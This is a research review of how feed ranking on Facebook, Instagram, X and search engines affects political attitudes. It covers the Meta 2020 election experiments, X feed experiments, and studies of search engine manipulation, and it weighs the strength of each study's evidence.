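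The evidence that supply explains the imbalance is good for TikTok in Germany and weaker elsewhere. The engagement explanation fits what is known about how these systems work. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. But Prama and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both found a partisan gap that public engagement figures could not explain. That gap could come from private signals such as viewing time, a hidden political preference in the algorithm, or flaws in the audits.

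The case that feed algorithms were deliberately designed to favour someone is strongest for Musk's own account and weak for political parties. People sometimes overstate even the case for Musk. For example, Prama and colleagues state that X "significantly altered" its algorithm in July 2024 to promote his posts, but they cite a report by Graham and Andrejevic, who only inferred a change from engagement figures.

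The companies have given partial answers. Twitter's researchers suggested in 2021 that the right's advantage might come from parties using the platform differently, and said the cause needed further study. X has said that Grok's political labels do not affect recommendations, but only in a code comment.

These audits are also a poor guide to the US midterms of November 2026. Morosini et al. and Ibrahim et al. published in 2026 but collected their data in 2024, before X moved to its Grok-based model. Researchers could now run matched posts from both parties through X's published ranker to test whether the scoring step alone produces a skew, but they would still need X's logs to learn what voters saw.

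## What happened when users were taken off Facebook's and Instagram's ranking?

For three months around the US presidential election of November 2020, a team of academics and Meta employees changed the feeds of randomly selected participants on Facebook and Instagram. It was the first large experiment to test whether feed ranking affects political attitudes, which audits of feed content cannot show. Participants' feeds changed a great deal, but their measured attitudes hardly changed.

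### Who took part and who controlled the research

Meta, then called Facebook, proposed the project in early 2020. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues without any say from Meta. The academics took no payment for the work, though nine of the 17 declared that they had received research grants from Meta.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, describes how Meta and the academics divided the work. Meta paid the costs, recruited most of the participants and held the raw data. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics reviewed the code that Meta's staff wrote to extract the data, but they could not inspect Meta's existing software for predicting users' political leanings and recognizing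 political posts.

The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and wording of each paper. Meta could reject a proposed study on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but it could not block a paper because of its results.

The team also registered 16 plans in advance, setting out its questions, hypotheses, methods and analyses. This made it harder to pick a convenient result, a danger that Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated with their 24 analyses of TikTok data. The team predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, but also political participation and knowledge of the campaign.

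To recruit for the Facebook experiments, Meta put an invitation at the top of people's feeds, and 14.6 million users saw it. Of these, 193,880 agreed to take part and 75,318 (about one in 200 of those who saw the invitation) completed both surveys that came before the experiments. Participants were warned in the consent form that their feeds might change, for example by showing more from some friends and less from others, but did not know which change they would get. They could earn at least $30 for completing the surveys.

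The people who agreed to take part differed from typical users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers weighted the survey answers to match Facebook's adult users on party, education, activity and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

### Three changes to the feed

All three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, giving some a chronological feed and leaving others with the ranked one. They ran a parallel test on Instagram.

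The chronological group spent 37% more time on the platform than the average US user, while the ranked group spent 73% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Switching to a chronological feed therefore cut users' time by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) incorrectly gives the reduction as 73%.

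On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 43% less uncivil content than the ranked feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1%, from a lower starting point, and uncivil content did not fall.

The ranked feed also contained more from sources that shared the user's politics (53.7%, compared with 48.1% in the chronological feed) and more from sources on the opposing side (20.7%, compared with 18.7%). In both feeds, people saw about 2.6 times as much from their own side as from the other. Ranking mainly displaced posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

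The second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants also learned less about the news, although this result is less certain to hold for all Facebook users. Reshares had brought people more news from trustworthy sources than false and partisan material.

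*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which involved 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook downranked everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, including nonpolitical posts. The researchers used the strongest penalty that would not leave some people with nearly empty feeds.

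On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 143 like-minded posts out of 267, while the treated group saw 92 out of 255. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than posts from the opposing side. Treated participants were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see. A technical fault briefly weakened the treatment on the day before the election and on election day.

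| Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from the opposing side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Time spent, relative to usual ranking | – | −21% | −5% | No significant change |
| Significant effect on affective polarization | – | None | None | None |

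All three papers report identical figures for the usual ranking, so the experiments apparently shared a control group. Their results are therefore less independent than if each experiment had used its own.

The two experiments by Guess and colleagues also found no significant change in issue polarization, meaning how far apart people are on policy. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on whether people said they had voted. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, or support for political violence.

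### How small an effect can the results rule out?

The table gives some of Nyhan and colleagues' results in standard deviations. The ranges for exposure and time are 95% confidence intervals, and those for attitudes show the effects that the researchers could not rule out.

| Effect of showing fewer like-minded posts | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to like-minded sources | −0.77 | −0.80 to −0.75 |
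| Exposure to the opposing side | +0.43 | +0.40 to +0.46 |
| Exposure to uncivil content | −0.15 | −0.18 to −0.13 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.02 | −0.050 to +0.004 |
| Seven attitude measures, including affective polarization | Each within ±0.03 | Within ±0.1 |
| Partisan consistency of vote choice and views of candidates | +0.056 | +0.001 to +0.111 |

On the 100-point scale in the earlier example, an effect of 0.03 would move the gap between someone's ratings of the two parties by less than one point, and an effect of 0.1 would move it by 2.5. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with poor digital skills, but none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

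The result in the last row of the table is the closest to an effect on votes. It suggests that people who saw fewer like-minded posts became slightly more partisan in their choices, the opposite of what echo chamber theory predicts. This may well be due to chance, since the result was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. But it was also the least precise of the eight main results.

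The experiment is good evidence against a large short-term effect on attitudes, but it was not large enough to detect a small effect on votes. Its planners calculated that about 24,500 participants would let them detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. A smaller effect could still decide a close state, since Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than one point each.

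The effects may have been small partly because politics is a minor part of Facebook. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' feeds. If the share was the same among the 51 like-minded posts the treatment removed each day, participants lost about seven political posts a day from their own side. They could still find partisan material on television, on other sites and in conversation.

### An unusual comparison feed

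Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the first papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Guess was more careful in a statement from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), saying that ranking substantially shapes what people see but that the team had found limited evidence of effects on attitudes and on behaviour off the platform.

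Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, then pointed out that Facebook's ranked feed had itself been unusual that autumn. Facebook had prepared 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts around the election. González-Bailón and colleagues later pieced together when it used them, from a leaked congressional memo, news reports and a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Several changes took place during the experiments:

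- **9 October.** Facebook began slowing the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation.
- **5 November.** It began demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and posts by users who had repeatedly shared false claims.
- **7 November.** It began to boost news publishers with high quality scores and demote those with low ones.
- **30 November to 10 December.** It ended all of these measures, along with several others.

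Bagchi and colleagues tested the effect with a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had found that this kind of content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, 68.8% more common in the chronological feed). Some of that difference could have come from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal ranking.

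Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% from election day to the end of the experiment, which was 51 of its 91 days, and had no effect on the chronological feed. By this rough calculation, such content would have averaged about 3.0% of the ranked feed without the measures, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed, at 4.4%, would then have contained about 46% more of it than the ranked feed, instead of 69% more. Even if the measures had made the same cut on all 91 days, the difference would still have been about 28%. Facebook's normal ranking probably did reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources in 2020, but by less than the published figure suggests.

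The 24% figure is uncertain. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources stayed low until 8 March 2021, even though Facebook had ended its news-quality measure on 10 December. Other measures stayed in force or returned after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, and changes in the news may also have helped keep the share low. But the emergency measures probably had some effect, because González-Bailón and colleagues also found sharp drops in the spread of misinformation during periods of aggressive moderation near the election.

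The original authors replied that their results had always been a comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to other periods, noted that they had warned about this in their paper, and said its overall conclusions still stood. The paper did include a warning that a different ranking system might give different results, but it did not mention the 63 measures.

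The reply is right that the experiment's comparison is still fair. Users were randomly assigned and both groups were studied during the same autumn, so the difference between them shows the effect of a chronological feed relative to the feed Facebook was running then. Bagchi and colleagues are also right that readers can learn less from this about Facebook in an ordinary month.

Their criticism also weakens the findings on exposure more than those on attitudes. The emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, which widened the gap between it and the chronological feed, yet attitudes still did not detectably change. In the other two experiments, however, the treatment itself reduced untrustworthy content. If the ranked feed already contained less of it than usual, those treatments had less to remove and may have been weaker tests than in a normal year.

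Meta said it had been open about the measures. Clegg told USA Today in September 2020 that the company had contingency plans, but he would not discuss them. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom the team appointed to observe the project, said the researchers did not widely discuss the subject. When the lead academics on the later paper asked Meta for details, the company refused because publicity might make the measures less effective in future.

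### Short treatments and long-formed habits

The first survey after the election opened only six weeks into the experiments, and the last closed at three months. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and any effect of those years on their opinions would have been present in both groups. Earlier ranking may also still affect what people see, through the accounts it led them to follow. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is slight evidence against this concern, but their study included nobody new to social media.

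The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. As in Twitter's seven-country experiment, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through ranked feeds. If everyone had switched, politicians and publishers would have had less reason to write for the ranking system, and participants' friends might have talked about different things.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought it would be unethical to increase it. More like-minded content might increase polarization even if less does not reduce it. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, who worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, makes a rough estimate of how much the experiments' limits matter. He puts the effect on affective polarization in all three experiments below 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of about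 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments measured, after allowing for longer exposure, larger changes and the influence of friends. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, a little over half of the national increase. He also says the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole increase, but on these figures that would require a multiplier of about 37. He doubts that social media caused most of it, because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

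The project also depended on Meta. In a *Science* article quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission from Meta" and not a model for later collaborations. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he also said that Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show only small effects and had pushed to finish those papers first. This would not bias any individual estimate, but it influenced which results the public heard first.

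Nobody can now repeat the experiments on the same system. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, said the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. Facebook has since filled much more of its feed with recommended posts from strangers, so switching off ranking today would remove far more of what people see.

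## What happens when ranking is switched on or re-ordered?

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had mostly used it for years. An experiment on X also did the reverse, giving the ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one, and their opinions on several political issues moved to the right. Other researchers left X's ranking on but re-ordered the posts to show more or less partisan hostility, which changed how warmly people felt towards the other party.

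### Two experiments in one

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment in the summer of 2023. They could do it without X's help because X let every user choose between an algorithmic "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one.

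The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Participants could earn $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and completing a second survey, and 4,965 completed both surveys. Of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed.

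| Answer in the second survey | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

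Switching the algorithm on raised these figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points respectively, before rounding. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. All three estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky question runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

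Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the index, with an estimate of 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. This result is statistically distinguishable from the effect of switching the algorithm on. The published figures imply an interval from about 0.03 to the left to 0.06 to the right. That excludes a full reversal of the effect of switching on, which would have moved people 0.12 to the left.

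Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, announced in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that X's algorithms can shift opinion "in a pro-Republican direction". That fairly describes people's views on issues, but readers could easily take it to mean that people moved towards the Republican Party.

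### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. It ran for 784 people at the first survey and 599 at the second. The language model Llama 3 then classified the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
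| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Gauthier and colleagues compared each person's two feeds and found that conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic one and liberal posts 3.1% more common. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more common, and posts from news organizations were 58.1% less common. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other feed.

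The algorithm shifted these feeds to the right, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the algorithmic feed by almost two to one, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Activists on both sides took up more of the feed. The largest political change was the drop in news, which may be connected to the low view counts that Galeazzi and colleagues found for tweets linking to news sites.

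The amount of conservative content cannot by itself explain the change in opinions. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet their views hardly changed. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, but they accounted for most of the shift in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this group was more receptive to conservative messages, but warn that the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

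The source of the posts may also have mattered. The algorithm gave the biggest boost to activists from the user's own side, so a Republican who switched it on would typically have seen fewer news reports and more posts from conservative activists. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on followed relatively more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and more conservative activists (by 0.18). They showed no significant increase in following liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

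A few new follows can change a chronological feed a great deal. Suppose Elena follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 daily posts. She switches the algorithm on, discovers three activists who each post 20 times a day, and follows them. When she switches back, her feed has 160 daily posts, and 60 of them (37.5%) come from just 3 of the 53 accounts she now follows.

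Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in real feeds. After the experiment, they compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had never switched. The feeds of those who had switched contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts, a difference of 9.0 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5). The feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

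People who had used the algorithmic feed for years had already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts in the chronological feed. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect.

### How strong is the X evidence?

There is fairly good evidence that switching the algorithm on changed opinions. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and if the feed had no effect, a difference as large as the one on the combined index would arise by chance only about four times in 1,000. But the result comes from about 1,200 people, and the evidence about whom they followed comes from only 556 of them.

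Imperfect compliance would make the published figures understate the effect of using the algorithmic feed, but it could not have created a false effect, because the figures are intention-to-treat effects. In the full sample, 85.4% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, though some may have exaggerated because they were being paid. Among those who agreed to install the extension, it recorded 89.2% on the correct feed. People told to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than people told to stay (22.7% and 20.9%), but the researchers found that this did not account for their results.

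The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain, because it relies on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. The chronological users were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% compared with 68%). The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control, which could affect both the feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

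The survey averages give the persistence explanation some support. On all three questions in the first table, people who spent seven weeks with the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along, while people who stayed on the chronological feed differed. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm had already influenced its regular users, but it could also be a coincidence, since the two starting groups were different kinds of people.

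No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. A press release carried by Nature Asia said that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but the researchers inferred this from the accounts followed by the group whose algorithm was switched on and from the lack of change in a different group. The paper's phrase "initial exposure" is also a little misleading, because the algorithmic feed was the default and most of the chronological users had probably tried it before.

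Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praise the experiment but mostly disagree with broader readings of it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the shift was a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in this setting but might favour the left in another country. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, considers the persistence hypothesis the study's most important contribution, but says the study does not demonstrate mass manipulation. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out that it does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

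X has also changed a great deal since the experiment, which ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump and more than two years before X moved to its Grok-based ranking model. Any effect today could run in a different direction, particularly if X now shows people more of what they dislike. ITHome's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that the August 2026 study of anger on X collected both feeds from 715 American users and asked about their personal values. The algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values, as Petrova (2026) also reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. This might be why the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts in 2023 without persuading them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the company had since cut recommendations of such "rage bait" by a factor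 of ten, but his statement alone doesn't establish that it did.

### Changing how much hostility people see

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news people see, how popular the posts are and how many come from strangers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change. They left X's algorithm on and used a browser extension to re-order the posts it selected, also without the company's help.

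An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. When a participant opened the For You feed on a computer, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. The server then returned the re-ordered feed, which added about three seconds to the first load.

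The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and ran two parallel experiments. In one, they pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, they added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to match each treated participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unaltered. All participants first saw their normal feeds for three days, and the changes then lasted seven days.

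| Result, compared with the control group | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth reported while scrolling (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger reported while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The intervals for the day-after results only just exclude zero, running from 0.15 to 4.06 for less hostility in the feed and from −4.79 to −0.17 for more. But the two experiments had different participants and produced opposite effects, as predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation for both results together than for either alone. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of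 X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

Surprisingly, increasing hostile posts by 23% had about as large an effect as cutting them by 91%. The added posts all came from the participant's own side and may have been harsher or more prominent than the ones X would have shown anyway. The estimates are also too imprecise to establish that the two effects were equal in size.

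Piccardi and colleagues measured people's feelings towards the other party but not towards their own, so they cannot say whether the gap between the two changed. They took their final survey the day after the changes ended, and it did not show the differences in anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, said that the effects might fade or build up over time.

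Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees roughly equals three years of natural change in American polarization, a comparison the researchers also make. The comparison is useful for judging the size of the effect, but nobody knows whether the two-degree change lasted a week, whereas the national change has lasted for decades.

### A six-month test on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties and the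 other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Some of that narrowing came from people rating their own party lower, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

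All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but only two were statistically significant on their own. These were for the ranking that also moved down outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The added news did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. The researchers also found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

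Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. A platform could make its feed a little less polarizing without people using it much less, but they might enjoy it less.

The experiment's last survey, in January 2025, still found an effect after months of altered feeds. The effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week, which is weak evidence that such effects don't keep growing, since the two teams made different changes. Neither experiment shows whether the effects would last after a return to the normal feed.

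The result is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the average effect on polarization was statistically significant at the 5% level without a correction for testing that many. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. But the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might produce a larger effect.

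### Can these results and Meta's null results all be true?

The results from X and Meta are compatible. Switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes on X, Facebook or Instagram. Switching X's algorithm on changed opinions about current issues, such as the Trump investigations, but the Meta experiments did not test switching an algorithm on. The switch on X had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Opinions about current issues are probably easier to influence than loyalty to a party.

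The re-ranking experiments did affect feelings about the parties, but the effects were small. Stray and colleagues found an average effect on affective polarization of 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect when they reduced like-minded posts on Facebook, but they could only rule out effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. Both teams could therefore have been measuring effects of about the same size.

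The experiments also removed different kinds of posts. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, regardless of their content, so participants saw roughly seven fewer political posts a day from their own side. Participants in the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6% were hostile by the researchers' definition. A 91% cut would remove around 15 hostile posts a day. This would plausibly affect people's feelings more than losing a smaller number of political posts, many of them mild.

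Timing and platform could also matter. Facebook was using emergency measures in autumn 2020, and X in 2023 was more political and had a different owner. In a commentary summarized in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), Joshua Tucker, one of the Meta project's two academic leaders, and his colleague Jenny Allen warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings.

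Researchers still disagree about what Meta's null results mean. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that the effects of ranking persist after it is switched off, removing it from long-standing users reveals little about its total effect, because they keep the accounts they followed and the opinions they formed under it. If users of the chronological feed are simply more responsive to a change of feed, the null results are better evidence that ranking has little influence on most people.

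An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning new users to an algorithmic or chronological feed, then moving some of the algorithmic group to the chronological feed a year later. If the algorithmic group's opinions shifted and stayed shifted after the move, that would support persistence. If they never shifted, the asymmetry on X would more likely reflect the kind of person who chooses a chronological feed. Only a platform could easily run this test, since outsiders have no practical way to recruit people as they sign up.

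## Can search results and trending lists sway voters?

Search engines also rank what people see, but in response to a question. An undecided voter who looks up two candidates may be easier to influence than someone scrolling past a political post. In experiments with a mock search engine, changing the order of the results changed how many people said they would vote for each candidate. Nobody has shown that a real search engine changed the outcome of an election this way. Trending lists are easier to manipulate than search results, but appearing on one seems to give a topic only a small and brief boost.

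### The search engine manipulation effect

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported five such experiments, with 4,556 participants, in the journal PNAS in 2015. Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on the mock search engine and stated their choice again. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America’s Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

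All participants could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first and those most favourable to the opponent last, while another group saw the reverse. In the American experiments, a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.

The first three experiments each tested 102 people in San Diego, who chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. The fourth repeated the test online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth tested 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 national election who had not yet voted. Each of these voters saw search results favouring one of the three main candidates.

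Epstein and Robertson measured the effect with what they called vote manipulation power (VMP):

**VMP = (supporters after searching − supporters before) ÷ supporters before**

"Supporters" are people who said they would vote for the candidate their results favoured. Suppose 100 undecided voters see results favouring Candidate A. If A has 40 supporters before the search and 50 after it, the VMP is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If A goes from 20 supporters to 30, the VMP is 50%, although A has again gained ten voters out of 100. A VMP of 50% therefore does not mean that half the voters changed their minds. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the net gain as a share of everyone who saw biased results.

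| Experiment | People shown biased results | Supporters, before → after | VMP | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 points |
| 2. San Diego | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 points |
| 3. San Diego | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 points |
| 4. United States, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 points |
| 5. India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

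According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift voting preferences "by 20% or more", but the only experiment with real voters in a live campaign, in India, found about half that. The researchers raised the Indian figure to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had reacted against the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a manipulator would not target such people, but excluding people because they moved the wrong way is bound to make the effect look larger.

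The bias was also easy to hide. In the first experiment, a quarter of the people shown biased results seemed to notice. In the third, the researchers moved one result favouring the opponent up to third place, and nobody seemed to notice. However, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings "bothered" people, and they acknowledge that this probably missed some who saw the bias.

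### Replications, warnings and search suggestions

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. A banner warning that the results favoured one candidate reduced it to 22.1%, and also marking which candidate each result favoured reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating pages that favoured one candidate with pages that favoured the other prevented the effect.

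Biased search results can also shift opinions on subjects other than elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li found shifts of 17.8% to 30.9% among people without strong views. In a 2024 study by other researchers, *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, a ranking's bias helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles.

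People with firm opinions respond differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) studied 257 people who already held a view on the topic. Of these, 19% abandoned the search, and the researchers think they were probably reacting against what they saw. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested labels showing which side each result took and found no evidence that the labels changed strongly held opinions.

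Search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary above the links. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary's position. Effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were smaller, and not all were statistically significant. The experiment did not cover candidates or votes.

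The suggestions a search engine shows as people type can also influence them before they see any results. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, reported that hiding negative suggestions for one side while showing them for the other could turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into a 90/10 split. They attribute this to people being drawn to negative suggestions. A later version of the study, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, found that negative suggestions got far more clicks than neutral or positive ones.

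Epstein's testimony includes screenshots from 2016 as evidence that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton. Google said at the time that its software avoided offensive or disparaging suggestions alongside any person's name. A general rule like that could produce the same screenshots, so a fair test would compare suggestions for many politicians on the same days. The 90-to-10 figure comes from an experiment, so it doesn't measure how many voters a missing suggestion affected.

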